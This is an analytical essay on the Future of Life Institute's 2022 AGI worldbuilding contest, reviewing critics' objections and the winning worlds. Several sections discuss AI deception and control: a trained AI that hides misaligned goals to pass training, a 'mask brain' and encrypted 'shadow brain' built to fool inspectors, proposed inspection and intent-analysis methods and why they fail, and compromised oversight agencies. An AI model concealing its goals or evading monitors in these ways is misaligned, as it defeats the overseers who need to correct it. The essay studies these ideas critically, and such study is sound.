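Wagner's main defence was that the rules set a goal. The institute had picked things that almost everybody could want, such as peace, better technology and growth that is fast but not bewildering. Entrants had to work out whether there was any plausible way to get there. Wagner agreed that the goal was unlikely, but said the same was true of any very ambitious company's business plan. Wagner's example, evidently SpaceX, was a company that planned to build a private rocket, make a bigger one with money from NASA cargo contracts, learn to reuse it, earn a fortune from satellite internet and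 then colonise Mars. At the start, this plan would have sounded like an overly specific science fiction story.

Wagner used made-up probabilities to illustrate the limits of this. If AI has a 70% chance of killing everyone and a 30% chance of turning out well, it is fine to write about the 30%. If the chance of a good outcome is 0.001%, the story may mislead people. Wagner would object to a story in which the US has a communist revolution and, against all historical experience, hardly anyone is hurt and central planning works perfectly. Wagner would look more kindly on an attempt to find the most peaceful route to a new kind of government, including the difficult steps.

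The contest's world can be placed on this scale with a crude guess. Multiplying the 20% chance of a takeoff longer than five years by Wagner's 30% chance of a good outcome gives 6%, if the two are independent. They probably aren't, because a slow takeoff gives people more time to get things right, which would raise the figure. The other rules, about the great powers and the absence of major wars, would lower it. The result might be a few per cent, which is still thousands of times more likely than the kind of story Wagner thought misleading.

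The comparison with a company is less convincing. SpaceX could follow its own plan, and each stage was supposed to help pay for the next. In the contest's world, the US, the EU and China all have to cooperate, or at least hold back, and any of them may have reasons not to. If a rocket company fails, its investors lose their money and somebody else can try again, but a world that builds AGI on a bad plan may not get another attempt. These differences are a reason to put more effort into the steps that depend on other people, though they don't make it wrong to have a goal.

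Wagner raised a further problem, which the organisers did not answer in the thread. The most workable route to a good 2045 might be one the institute would be unwilling to publish, such as a small, secretive group at an AI company taking control and using it wisely. Entrants who wanted to win would then write about governments coming together, even if they thought this less likely to work. Readers would have no way of knowing whether the winners had done this.

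On balance, Wagner's defence is good enough to justify holding the contest. Czynski has a stronger case about messaging, because the institute hoped to use ideas from the winning worlds when it talked to the public about AGI. Showing people a hopeful picture with a few per cent chance of coming true is honest only if they are also told how unlikely it is. The contest asked entrants for Gini coefficients and life expectancies, but not for how likely they thought their world was.

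### The same assumptions in late 2026

Some of the critics' claims from 2022 look less plausible now. Czynski doubted that many developers would have AI of similar ability, because most of the big advances until then had come from DeepMind. By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models at or near the frontier, and the best Chinese models are only some months behind. This makes a balance between the US and China easier to imagine, though the EU's place in it is harder to explain because none of the leading developers is based there.

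Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are a bigger problem for the contest's premise. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thinks a minimal form of AGI will more likely than not exist by 2028. A minimal AGI is presumably less capable than one that matches humans at every task, and Legg works for a company trying to build AGI, so he may be too optimistic. But if AGI in the contest's sense also arrived in 2028, it would have existed for 17 years by 2045.

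The rules allowed for this, since they specified *at least* five years. But Shah's defence of them works much better for five years than for 17. The table applies his minimum timetable to two arrival dates.

| Stage of a slow takeoff | Growth per year | AGI in 2040 | AGI in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the eight-year doubling | About 9% | 2040–2044 | 2028–2032 |
| Two-year doubling | About 41% | 2044–2046 | 2032–2034 |
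| Earliest start of a six-month doubling | About 300% | 2046 | 2034 |

If AGI arrives in 2040, the contest's 2045 falls just before the fastest growth begins. If it arrives in 2028, that growth could begin 11 years before 2045. Shah's figures are a minimum, so a slow takeoff could last longer. AGI may also exist for years before the economy grows by 9%, because businesses take time to reorganise. World growth in 2026 is still far below that rate. Even so, an entrant who assumes AGI in 2028 would have to explain why takeoff lasted nearly three times as long as Shah's minimum, or who had slowed it down.

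Kokotajlo and the writer Scott Alexander introduced a much faster scenario, *AI 2027*, in the podcast interview *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (Alexander and Kokotajlo, 2025). In it, AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence potentially follows in 2028, so people in 2045 would have lived with superintelligence for 17 years. The first critic's doubts about the US, the EU and China would then be very hard to answer unless, as Kokotajlo suggested, the AI itself chose to keep all three going.

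The same argument continues on other subjects. *The future will be weirder than that*, a more recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the claim that AGI alone would not end bans on cultivated meat, since the farm lobby would still want them. The post argues that there is no obvious reason why the politics of 2026 should have any force after AGI. It adds that even if people solve alignment, nobody has yet worked out how to describe a world after AGI in which current law still applies. The 2022 contest asked entrants to describe something close to such a world in answers of a few hundred words each.

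If AGI arrives early, the contest's timing of AGI also looks like one of Kokotajlo's easy settings. An entrant who chose 2040 gave the world 18 years to prepare. The global monitoring in Wood's timeline starts in 2032, four years too late if AGI arrives in 2028. If the institute ran the contest again and kept the five-year gap between AGI and the year of the setting, it would have to move the setting from 2045 to about 2033. Entrants would then have seven years of history to write instead of 23, with only the first year or two left for treaties, new institutions and everything else that has to happen before AGI.

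## The first- and second-place worlds

The winner, Mako Yass, is a programmer from Auckland who calls himself a "stray philosopher-designer". He said on the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World*, a 2023 podcast series about the winning entries, that he entered mainly because other people kept saying it was impossible to satisfy the ground rules. He thought they had a very good point, but that it had some holes he could probably get through.

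His world, *To Light*, was entry 281 and won first prize. *Core Central*, by seven Cambridge researchers, shared second place. The other second prize seems to have gone to *Crossing Points*, whose five authors included three PhD students at Bristol, but the podcast's notes and its presenter differ on whether it came second or third.

Life is very different in the three worlds. In Yass's world, some people have moved into vast structures around the sun by 2045. In *Crossing Points*, an Indonesian grandfather still complains that his AI doctor doesn't understand his dialect.

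### Getting an AGI to confess

Yass starts from the view that if developers keep training more powerful AI systems, one of them will suddenly begin to make its own plans, and nobody will then be able to switch it off. He also expects it to have the wrong goals. Yass (2022) explains why in a long appendix to the entry, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose a system's goal is to make as many tetrahedral shapes as possible. It can't do much about this inside a laboratory, and it has to pass its training to get out, so it behaves exactly as its trainers would like. A system with good goals would do the same, so the trainers can't tell the two apart by their scores, and further training doesn't correct the bad goal.

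In *To Light*, researchers deal with this by inspecting an AI's expectations before releasing it. Yass calls the method "demoncatting", short for demonstrating a cataclysmic trajectory. The inspectors begin by working out how the AI stores what it knows. They can't read its internal symbols, but they can guess some of the facts that any well-informed system must have. In Yass's toy example, A and C are both B, and A is D C, which could mean almost anything. As the inspectors add more relations, fewer readings fit, until the only one left is that the sky (A) and the ocean (C) are both blue (B), and the sky is above (D) the ocean. With a real AI, they would have to match a huge web of common knowledge to part of the AI's even larger web, which is a hard computational problem. Yass isn't sure that the AI's knowledge would be legible enough for this to work.

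If it does work, the inspectors find the process the AI uses to look up answers for itself and insert their own questions into it. The AI should answer these as honestly as it answers itself, because it doesn't know anybody is asking. One question is whether, if the AI had free and unmonitored access to the internet, things like humans would still be walking around in an earth-like environment 100 years later.

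Yass would rather not ask in English, since the parts of an AI that handle language are the parts most able to lie. He proposes very literal questions instead. One of them defines a probable human as a skeleton-shaped pattern of calcium carbonate with certain other chemicals around it, then asks how many there are now and how many the AI expects in 1,000 years. (Bone is mostly calcium phosphate, so an AI that took this literally might report that there are no humans today. Asking for today's number first is a good way to catch that sort of mistake.)

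The inspectors then take the answers to world leaders. An actual AI that expects its own release to end in human extinction is harder to dismiss than an argument that AI might be dangerous one day. By then, AI companies in Yass's world have begun to coordinate through a Human Alignment Taskforce. Frightened governments go further and set up the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence (AWSAI). Every institution doing advanced AI research must join, and all the major powers take part. AWSAI's researchers work together in secure virtual spaces and eventually build a safe AGI.

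Virtual reality makes this easier. By 2037 the average user spends almost 90% of waking hours in it, through a headset the size of ordinary glasses. Yass hopes that organisations will find it difficult to stay separate when their staff can meet outsiders as easily as colleagues, and that arms races may then become impossible. This seems too hopeful, because rival scientists can already call each other, and governments that want to keep secrets forbid them to.

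### The mask and the shadow

The original entry accidentally implied that the inspection was a reliable test of whether an AI was aligned. The organisers let Yass correct this, and much of the appendix explains why the inspection isn't reliable.

An AI that expects an inspection might prepare by splitting itself in two. Most of it would become what Yass calls a mask brain, which sincerely believes that it has a duty to humanity. A much smaller shadow brain would keep the original goal, encrypt its thoughts and wait until nobody was watching. Inspectors who sampled the AI's thoughts at random would nearly always sample the mask's, and the mask would tell them, truthfully as far as it knew, that there was nothing to worry about.

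Yass thinks that trying to stop the AI from finding out that inspectors exist would fail, because any good reasoner prefers simple explanations. An AI that knows only about its data centre and its training data has to ask where they came from. If it supposes that they have always existed, it has to assume a very complicated object for no reason. The explanation that simple laws of physics led to life, and that living things built the data centre, takes longer to state but rests on simpler assumptions. The AI therefore concludes that somebody made it, and can go on to guess that its makers might look inside.

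Yass had noticed the problem before the deadline and set it aside to finish the entry. He says he doesn't know how to prevent it. One of his rough ideas is to inspect the AI early, if there is a period when it can already reason but hasn't yet realised that it has makers.

He argues that the plan still works because the inspection only has to catch enough dangerous AIs to convince leaders that the danger is real. That is a fair defence of using the inspection to persuade leaders. But governments that had such a method would surely apply it to the next AI as well, and a clean result would reassure them. Kokotajlo had warned about this sort of false reassurance during the contest.

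In other respects *To Light* is close to what Kokotajlo wanted. Yass doesn't play down the danger of AGI, and most of his optimism is about how people respond to it. He said that before the contest he could see no solution to the geopolitical problem and hoped companies would do the right thing, but entering made him think of one. That is some evidence for the institute's claim that worldbuilding can generate policy ideas. His solution is also the most fragile part of the world, because nearly everything in *To Light* depends on rival powers reacting to a frightening demonstration by working together.

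The little evidence from 2026 isn't very encouraging. The Future of Life Institute headed its August newsletter "The most urgent warning shot yet" and listed a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI first among the contents. The same issue reported that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for the option of a slowdown. By December, nothing like AWSAI existed. Smaller warnings have not been enough, but Yass could still be right, because an AI that confessed to expecting human extinction would be far more alarming than any incident so far.

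### Brightmoss and the people who refuse it

Before AWSAI's AGI can do what humanity wants, somebody has to decide what that is. In Yass's timeline, a convention agrees on a method for combining everyone's preferences after a week of relaxed discussion. Yass admits that he still laughs at that line. He wrote it because he didn't want to publish a prediction of endless conflict that might help cause it. The choice makes sense in a hopeful story, but it skips what may be the hardest political question in the timeline.

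The AGI then spreads across the world and absorbs each person's wishes so thoroughly that it stops being a separate agent and becomes something people call Peace.

Its first great gift is Brightmoss, a pill that prevents most diseases, extends life and partly reverses the ageing of the mind. Drones shaped like doves deliver it free. Similar doves appear in *Terra Ignota*, a series of novels that Yass cites as an influence, though he felt at the time that no other shape was possible. Brightmoss is partly alive and goes on living in the body. Yass expected this to scare people, so he chose a friendly name that makes it clear. Mosses have long been used as medicine, and few people are disgusted by the idea of eating one.

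Tempering comes later and moves a person's mind into a tougher form that can last for billions of years. Yass has no concrete idea of how it works and doesn't think anyone today could. Everybody also receives an equal share of humanity's future resources, including those in space. Yass hopes that excellent financial advice for all will keep the shares roughly equal, but he doesn't claim to know exactly how the system would work.

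The remaining problem is that some people refuse the pill. One of the two stories is set in a community that has withdrawn from modern technology. A man there calls the pill Apophys, after a flesh-eating fungus, because of a superficial resemblance mentioned in some early reports. The side effects he fears will never happen, but many people die because they believe the rumour. Wagner's post about the finalists also described Brightmoss as a fungal organism, and Yass explained in the comments that this was only a story people tell at the retreats.

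Nobody in *To Light* forces the holdouts to take anything, and they are welcome if they change their minds. Yass still regards each of their deaths as a tragedy. He thinks very few people would live this way and concedes that he never made this clear. Readers who see ageing and death as part of a good life will find people who share their view treated as the main remaining problem, which is odd for a world that is supposed to appeal to almost everyone.

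A reader named Theodore said it was absurd that such a world had won when the real problem was capitalism and money in politics. Yass replied that most people should keep working on social and economic reform, but he thought it would have been dishonest to depict a future in which those reforms turned out to be especially important to history.

Yass also admits smaller faults in the appendix. Automatic defences against assassination by drone kill 593 birds in a year and a half, though he would expect no more than ten such accidents. Tempering takes over four years to become free, which he calls a "complete goof", since the tempered would have the wealth and the desire to share it sooner. Some inhabitants fear that their world is a simulation that will be shut down once it reaches peace. They are right in a sense, because Yass stopped imagining their world at 2045, where the contest's timeline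 ended.

He also ran out of time for the media piece. He had wanted to make a radio play with a friend, but the writing took so long that he instead drew golden footprints leading through a dark wood towards a great light. His entry won first prize with that one drawing, so entrants who worried about having to make a film may have worried too much.

### One system for every government

Yass worked alone, while *Core Central* came out of a series of meetings. Lara Mani, who studies how to communicate catastrophic risks, gathered six colleagues from two Cambridge centres that work on AI and existential risk. According to *Imagine A World*, several had been thinking of entering separately. They enjoyed talking so much that they made no real progress for quite a long time, until the deadline forced them to write things down. Each worked on different parts, which they then had to fit together.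 Henry Shevlin, one of the philosophers in the team, thinks this made the world more realistic, because seven authors produce something closer to the mess of real history than one author with a single story.

The team found optimism difficult and held back for much of the process. Mani said that some of them had never tried to think hopefully about these futures, because their job is to think about what could go wrong.

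In their history, several scares about runaway AI push researchers to work on controlling and understanding it, and funding for alignment rises enormously from the late 2020s. AGI arrives in 2040. Its builders copy the general pattern of connections in a human brain, without uploading any particular person, and train a new mind on that basis. They don't develop it from the neural networks of the early 2020s.

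The result is called the Core system. Its headquarters, Core Central, runs on the largest supercomputer ever built, which lies underground in Marie Byrd Land, a part of Antarctica that no country claims. CSER, the Cambridge centre that employs most of the team, explains in its own summary that Core Central directs continental and regional Cores, and that other Cores specialise in subjects such as health or education. (The summary calls the world *Meraki*.)

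These Cores have to make many decisions for themselves because of the distances involved. Even along a straight optical cable, a signal from Marie Byrd Land would take about 80 milliseconds to reach London. A person would hardly notice, but John Burden, the AI researcher who designed much of the system, describes such delays as almost agonising for a very fast mind. He modelled the system on the octopus, which has a large share of its nerve cells in its arms.

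Most people rarely notice the Cores, which are too alien to talk to. People deal instead with Avatars, cheerful and usually humanoid machines that work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. Burden, quoted by CSER, explains that Avatars keep more personality than the Cores but exchange information with Core Central almost constantly. People no longer need to work for a living, and many study or take up hobbies. Some have robot butlers, and some have artificial friends on Facebook.

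A country that lets the Cores help with its decisions soon has higher living standards than its neighbours, so the neighbours join too. By 2043, three years after AGI, every government has brought the system into its administration. Countries that hold out fall behind. Burden said this made him uncomfortable and that he was still unsure how he felt about that part of the work.

The explanation also has a gap. Burden expects dictators to lose their unchecked power in this transition, which would give them a strong reason to refuse it, however much their people would gain. Some dictators have kept their countries poor for decades, so three years seems very short for all of them to give in.

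### Who watches the Cores

The team's main safety method is intent analysis, in which overseers examine what an AI is trying to do, and how it plans to do it, before it acts. Burden illustrated the need with a story by the video-maker Tom Scott about an AI whose job is to remove unlicensed music. The AI realises that people remember a lot of unlicensed music, and deletes it from their memories. An inspector would have had to examine the AI's plan to see the danger, because its goal looked harmless. Burden acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to do intent analysis, and that an AI might deceive itself about its own intentions. Such self-deception is essentially the problem of Yass's mask brain, and the Cambridge team has no answer to it either.

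After AGI arrives, the main safeguard is the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, a UN agency with about 10,000 human staff. Its officers check that Core Central takes account of the values of different cultures. Core Central removes any Core that goes wrong.

The agency's independence is doubtful. An AI system founded it, and some of its officers are Avatars, which take instructions from the Cores they are supposed to check. Burden was clear that the agency could only keep an already aligned system on course and could not have aligned it. *Core Central* therefore depends most on people having got the AI's goals right before they handed it the world's governments. The rise in funding makes this more likely, but the story doesn't describe what the researchers discovered with the money.

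The case for having only one such system is Burden's worry that two AGIs that both wanted to help humanity, but differed slightly about how, could end up in a power struggle with people caught in the middle. This is a serious argument, but any mistake in a single system would be much worse because no rival could resist it. Burden also allows that Core Central may do things that are unpopular at first to nudge society towards accepting its longer view. That could be wise, but a misaligned system might behave the same way, and the public would have trouble telling the difference.

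The Cores need a great deal of data about people. Burden assumed while writing that sharing it would be mostly voluntary and that the system would use techniques to hide people's identities. However, people who share more may get more benefits than those who refuse. He finds surveillance easier to accept from an inhuman system that doesn't judge anybody and has nothing to sell. But the team did include leaks of personal data for political purposes, so the information doesn't always stay with the machines.

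One story mentions people who don't want to be part of the system and argue for separate, local AIs, even though these would be less intelligent. When asked what would happen to these people, Burden said that nobody can please everyone all the time and left it as a problem for later. The team also discussed how to measure whether a law makes people's lives better. A government can end up pursuing anything it measures for its own sake, as with GDP. Burden hoped the Cores would avoid this by taking in many measurements at once, but he didn't sound certain.

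### An AGI that few people can afford

*Crossing Points* focuses less on AGI than on the people around it. Tashi Namgyal, who works on AI and music at Bristol, found the contest and entered with Elaine Czech and Vanessa Hanschke from the same laboratory. Czech studies technology for older adults, including people with dementia, and Hanschke studies how developers can build AI responsibly. Hanschke then brought in two friends she knew as an undergraduate in Edinburgh: Susan Lechelt, who researches emerging technologies, and Nicol Ogston, a civil servant who could contribute knowledge of politics.

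On *Imagine A World*, Hanschke objected to the usual picture of AI as something that exists in the cloud and works by magic. Real systems sit in data centres and use a lot of energy. She said ChatGPT had apparently cost $100 million to train and was nowhere near AGI. So in *Crossing Points*, AGI is huge and very expensive to run. A UN consortium regulates it heavily, and its users are mostly governments and large companies. In the US and the EU, AGIs act as oracles that help predict a policy's effects. Ordinary people know about them as they know about the economy, and can watch them debate philosophy on television.

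This makes the world much easier to keep safe. Regulators can inspect a few giant machines, and nobody can run a secret copy at home. But the world depends most on AGI staying expensive. If the cost of running one halved every year, a system that only a government could afford in 2040 would cost about a thirtieth as much by 2045. And an AGI that matches humans at every task could help design cheaper computers. The consortium would have to stop every government and company from using its AGI for that, even though each would save a lot of money by doing so.

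With AGI out of reach, simpler AI does most everyday work. A household robot cooks, cleans and harvests plants grown in the attic. Most meat is a mixture of plant-based and lab-grown material, partly because of cattle diseases in the 2030s. People climb rocks in virtual reality with equipment that makes their muscles feel the effort. Skill Jump, a popular AI tutor, suggests what each user might learn next. It began as a training system for employees, and an activist collective took it over when the company failed.

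Machines have taken over so much physical work that a "manual labour revolution" follows, and more countries pay everyone a basic income. Lechelt's interest in the history of housework influenced this part. Czech cited figures showing that housework fell from almost 60 hours a week early in the 20th century to 18 by 1975, after washing machines and other appliances spread. In this world, somebody still has to charge, update and repair the machines, and this unnoticed work tends to fall to women and carers. Artists do badly at first, when companies use AI to produce predictable entertainment, but recover later as people start to value things made slowly by hand.

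The team deliberately left many problems in its world. It didn't want technology to change human nature, and Czech found the idea of editing one's own desires almost dystopian. One result is a violent anti-technology movement whose members call themselves HUmen, for "heavily unplugged men". The team condemns the violence but treats the movement as a sign that something isn't working. The movement's complaint about data is reasonable, since people need to be in the system to use a passport or buy basic goods, and those with no data face discrimination when they try to emigrate. Many democracies also adopt a trust index, loosely based on China's social credit system, which is supposed to make people less isolated, though it is hard to see how it would do so for someone with an empty record.

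No one on the team is an economist, and Czech said they would need one to check whether their world was feasible, particularly its basic income. Hanschke struggled to imagine an AI solving the problem of exclusion, because AI learns from historical data and so from the world as it already is. The grandfather's trouble with his dialect follows from that view.

### Fighting over the AGI in a game

Ogston came up with the strangest institution in *Crossing Points*. An AGI decides where to put the world's stockpiles and trade routes so that countries have fewer reasons to fight. This works well enough that countries begin to fight over who controls the AGI. The AGI has foreseen this and creates a virtual space where they can wage war without hurting anyone. The winners gain shares that give them a say in how the AGI is updated.

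Czech compared the contests to betting on sport. If Russia and China were at war in the virtual space, other countries could back either side with their shares, giving that side more virtual resources. She also mentioned the Olympics as an earlier attempt to give nations a peaceful way to find out who is strongest.

The Olympics haven't ended war, and their prizes are only medals. In these contests, a country could lose influence over the supply of food and fuel. If it lost badly and had a large army, it might well refuse to accept the result. The contests can replace war only if governments would rather accept a defeat than break the agreement, and the AGI would need some way to ensure that. The contests also create a safety problem, because a country could win the right to alter the AGI by being good at virtual war, whether or not its alterations are wise.

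### What happens to the three great powers

Even so, *Crossing Points* comes closest to the ground rule that critics had attacked most, which required an uneasy balance of power. Its governments are still separate and competing, and the virtual wars are an attempt to manage the tension between them.

*Core Central* follows the rule only technically. Countries still exist in 2045 because its history ends with a vote on whether to unite under one world government, and the result isn't known. The EU has become more of a federation, and South America and Africa have formed unions too, which fits the rule about rising powers. But the rule was meant to exclude a world government, and three powers that have relied on the same AI for two years hardly balance each other. Burden said the final step would be nearly symbolic, since most of the joining would already have happened. Mani thought unity was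 a nice goal for a hopeful story but didn't know how realistic it was.

In *To Light* there is even less left to balance, because everyone owns an equal share of the future and a single AGI has integrated itself into all of them. AWSAI also exposes far more than AI research. Yass realised shortly before the deadline that inspections thorough enough to find every secret AI project would also uncover every other secret technology programme, which would presumably include weapons.

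This resembles the all-powerful but obedient AGI that Kokotajlo had asked the institute about. To anyone who finds that alarming, Yass answers that control by an aligned AI should be equivalent to control by humans, because an AI that cared about people would immediately give control back to them. The judges gave first prize to the world that had moved furthest from the balance of power, so the award did little to refute the critics who said that no plausible world could keep one.

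## The third-place worlds and other finalists

*Hall of Mirrors*, *Digital Nations*, *AI for the People* and *Computing Counsel* all came third. The remaining third prize seems to have gone to either *Crossing Points* or *Peace Through Prophecy*, by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley. The notes to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023) list both as second-place entries, but there were only two second prizes, and *Core Central* won one of them. If the presenter is right that *Crossing Points* came third, *Peace Through Prophecy* came second.

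The contest's critics had wanted to know what would slow AI down after AGI, and the teams gave different answers. Wagner's world relies on a treaty between the great powers. In *Hall of Mirrors* the only AGI is in quarantine, and in *Digital Nations* the AIs themselves don't want to change too quickly.

### Governments that get better at deciding

Wagner's team saw COVID as a warning. Most governments responded badly, even though experts had predicted a pandemic for decades and cheap countermeasures existed. AI would be a less familiar threat and might move faster. Some people who worry about it therefore hope to bypass governments: one developer would build an aligned superintelligence and use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, calls this a decent first plan but thinks it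 might work less well if many developers had AI of similar strength. *Peace Through Prophecy* is about a backup plan, in which governments become competent enough to deal with the problem together.

They improve by accident, starting in 2024, when China encourages its local governments to automate their paperwork. Most provinces settle for online services like Estonia's, but a few let AI models set certain taxes, or combine AI with prediction markets. These experiments go better than anyone expected, and other regions and then rival countries copy them to get the same economic growth. Each reform also makes the next one easier. For example, a new prediction market might recommend that the US replace its electoral college with a national popular vote.

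Columbia Law School (2026) describes a prediction market as an exchange for contracts that pay a dollar if a future event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 60 cents, traders are treating the event as about 60% likely. Someone with good reason to think the chance is 80% can expect to make 20 cents by buying one, and enough of these purchases will push the price up. This gives people who know something a reason to reveal it, and people who are usually wrong lose money.

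In Wagner's version of the US, voters still elect Congress, but Congress no longer passes laws or budgets directly. Instead, it chooses a weighted index of measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP, and traders bet on whether a proposed law would raise or lower it. The usual way to make this prediction is to run two markets. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if the index reaches some target in ten years. In one market the bets count only if the law passes, and in the other only if it fails. Traders in the market that doesn't apply get their money back. If the contract costs 62 cents in the "passes" market and 55 cents in the "fails" market, traders think the law would raise the chance of reaching the target by seven percentage points. In Wagner's world, the law would then pass automatically, as long as it is easy to understand and respects people's rights.

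The economist Robin Hanson proposed this system, called futarchy. The Nation (2026), which is hostile to the idea, describes it as a kind of replacement for democracy. That is a bit unfair to Wagner's version, because elected politicians still choose the goals. But they would have to put everything that matters into the index. A law that made people richer but cities unbearably noisy would pass unless the index included noise.

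Rich traders could also try to buy laws. A company that stood to gain $100 million from a law might be willing to lose $10 million pushing up the price in the "passes" market. Other traders could profit by betting against it, but only if they had enough money and were confident that the price was wrong. Fortune (2026) reports a similar concern about existing markets, in which large traders have outsize influence. It also quotes the economic commentator Kyla Scanlon, who complains that market odds establish a story about what will happen before Congress has had time to deliberate, which is how the country in *Peace Through Prophecy* is meant to work.

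Real prediction markets have grown since the contest, but mostly as a form of gambling. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, monthly trading has risen from millions of dollars to billions, but sport makes up 81% of the volume on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket, two of the largest exchanges. Traders also put $686,000 into a market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week. Governments that want good forecasts about laws will probably have to pay people to make them.

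The team filled its world with other experiments. Under liquid democracy, people can vote on an issue themselves or lend their vote to somebody they trust. Towns use quadratic funding to support libraries and parks, so that a project with many small donors gets more public money than one with a few rich ones. In the standard formula, the town adds up the square roots of the donations and squares the total. If 100 people give a dollar each, the project is entitled to $10,000, but if one person gives $100 it gets only the $100. (A real fund would have to scale these amounts down to fit its budget.)

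### Not knowing who would win

Better government doesn't prevent an arms race at first. In the 2030s, governments nationalise most of the top AI laboratories and put AI into their armed forces. Then in 2038, military AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending a more aggressive posture. Each side's response sets off the other side's systems. For about a day, the US and China each believe the other is invading, until their leaders talk. People call this the Flash Crash War, after the 2010 stock market crash in which automated systems reacted to one another too quickly for humans to follow.

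Two years later, the great powers sign the Delhi Accords. They merge their best laboratories into one Alignment Project, take control of chip factories and supercomputers, and ban dangerous research elsewhere. Companies and individuals can still use less powerful AI over the internet. The Accords also cap economic growth, which addresses some of the critics' doubts that the balance of power could survive five years of AGI.

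Wagner's explanation for why rivals would sign comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be poor has a selfish reason to want fair rules. Similarly, a country that doesn't know whether it would win an AI race has a reason to share the benefits.

In an invented example, the benefits of superintelligence are worth 100, the winner of a race would take all of them, and racing carries a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If the two countries cooperate, the risk falls to 5% and they split the benefits equally, so cooperating is worth 47.5 to each. A country that gives itself an even chance of winning values the race at 40 and should cooperate, while one that gives itself a 70% chance values it at 56 and should race.

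Uncertainty therefore helps only if neither government overestimates its chances. If both were 70% sure of winning, both would race, although at least one of them would have to be wrong. Wagner's own institutions make this harder, because a country with excellent prediction markets would want to know who was ahead in AI, and a confident answer would end the uncertainty. Wagner's second argument, which doesn't depend on the odds, is that the far future will be so strange and rich that it makes little sense to talk about countries winning or losing it. That may be true, but governments have fought over much less, and it would take unusually wise leaders to act on it. The crisis of 2038 probably does more to persuade them, much as the AI's confession does in *To Light*.

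By 2045 the Alignment Project still hasn't solved alignment. Several teams are trying different methods and attacking each other's work. They hope to build a superintelligence only a little above human ability that can help with further research. Wagner thinks the odds might be against even this cooperative world, and asked readers not to treat any of the contest's entries as evidence that things will be fine.

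### An AGI in quarantine

Michael Vassar, who led the work on *Hall of Mirrors*, used to be president of the Singularity Institute, an early organisation for research on AI risk. He told the Future of Life Institute that the overall vision was mostly his. Matija Franklin, a doctoral student in AI ethics, helped him judge which ideas were too weird, and Bryce Hidysmith wrote the stories and the music.

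The only AGI in this world is DeepMind's Siren. It has written some music and a few books on carefully chosen subjects. DeepMind screens people before letting them hear the music and monitors them afterwards. Siren has almost no other effect on the world. Vassar said this was by design, since giving it more than the tiniest amount of influence would end the world almost immediately.

It seems reckless to release Siren's music if Siren is so dangerous, because a mind far better than ours at everything would presumably be good at influencing people through songs and books. One of the two stories is about somebody who listens despite the warnings, reasonably assuming that music doesn't usually threaten humanity.

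Nobody else is close to building an AGI. Computing costs are high, few people have the expertise, and politics has made funding hard to get. Most people also can't tell Siren from the AI they already use, so they see no need for anything better. This last reason is clever, but it looks less plausible now, because investors impressed by existing AI have been very willing to pay for more.

Meanwhile, narrow AI, by which Vassar means systems like GPT, has changed nearly everything. These systems can do most things that schools and employers measure about as well as a respected expert. He compares them to the cartoon characters in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, who talk, have personalities and can survive a falling piano, but hardly any of whom can pursue a large plan. The AI systems could do all the white-collar work, but people keep their jobs for political and personal reasons. In most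 organisations, work consists of office politics, followed by sessions with an AI therapist to recover from it.

People gradually end up in separate media bubbles. When a child starts exploring, the first commercial or free product to get the child's attention learns what holds it and offers more, which shapes what the child wants next. Knowledgeable parents can choose the bubble, and after that it rarely changes. The largest bubble is Chinese, and its inhabitants spend much of their time perfecting their gratitude to their parents while machines watch and help. The second largest may consist of hundreds of millions of people trapped in pornography. Others live calmly in old people's homes, where AI filters their experience more kindly.

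Without a shared reality, many institutions stop working. The dollar collapses in the 2030s. Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart are almost the only American organisations still able to operate on a large scale. Most people owe more than they own and still get credit as a matter of policy. Cryptocurrency has made wealth so hard to trace that kidnapping gangs keep the best records of who is rich, and start-ups buy those records to find investors.

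But people are fairly comfortable. Energy is almost free, travel is cheap, and medicine is much better. Children learn at least four or five times faster, and deaths from drug overdoses and the like fall to about a third or a quarter of today's rate. Vassar thinks people from his 2045 would find our world far scarier than we would find theirs, though he added that we would soon be addicted to theirs. *Hall of Mirrors* is still hard to see as a world to aspire to because, although its inhabitants might say they are happy, the systems that decide what they see have also shaped what they want.

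Vassar doesn't expect it to happen either. He puts the chance that society would fall apart before reaching this point at over 70%, and maybe over 80%. He also thinks AGI will take much longer to arrive, and that humanity will probably survive for that reason. To satisfy the ground rules, he had to bring it forward. He called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive this fast and for people to handle it carefully enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of surviving. Critics had predicted that honest entrants would face this problem. Vassar solved it by including an AGI, as the rules required, and giving it almost nothing to do.

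### Digital people and nations without land

In *Digital Nations*, by contrast, more than 1,000 AGIs live among people by 2045, and some of them lead countries. Working in Nairobi, Conrad Whitaker, an adviser to start-ups, created this world with Dexter Findley, an aid worker and science fiction novelist, and Tracey Kamande, who runs a company that teaches science to children. They wanted to include events that people outside the West would notice. Whitaker mentioned the years of extreme drought in the north of Kenya, a country that gets most of its electricity from renewable sources and has done little to cause climate change.

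Climate change also creates the first digital nation. Rising seas force most Tongans to leave their islands, and the UN agrees to keep recognising Tonga as a state. It still issues passports and has a currency. Other communities then want the same status, starting with online groups that already organise much of their members' lives. People can belong to several digital nations and leave whenever they like. Whitaker guessed there might be about 200, ranging from something like a club to something like a government.

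Less than a year after the institute announced the winners, Tuvalu, another Pacific state, revealed plans to become the first digital nation, and it has since made a digital copy of the first land it expects to lose. Whitaker and Kamande hadn't known of any such plan when they entered, and learned about it from the institute. The match is impressive, but it supports only the first part of their idea. Tuvaluans were already a nation, and other governments have obvious reasons to sympathise with them. A nation of strangers who met online would find it harder to get recognition. Its citizens would also still have to live somewhere, and a passport is of little use unless a country with land lets its holder in.

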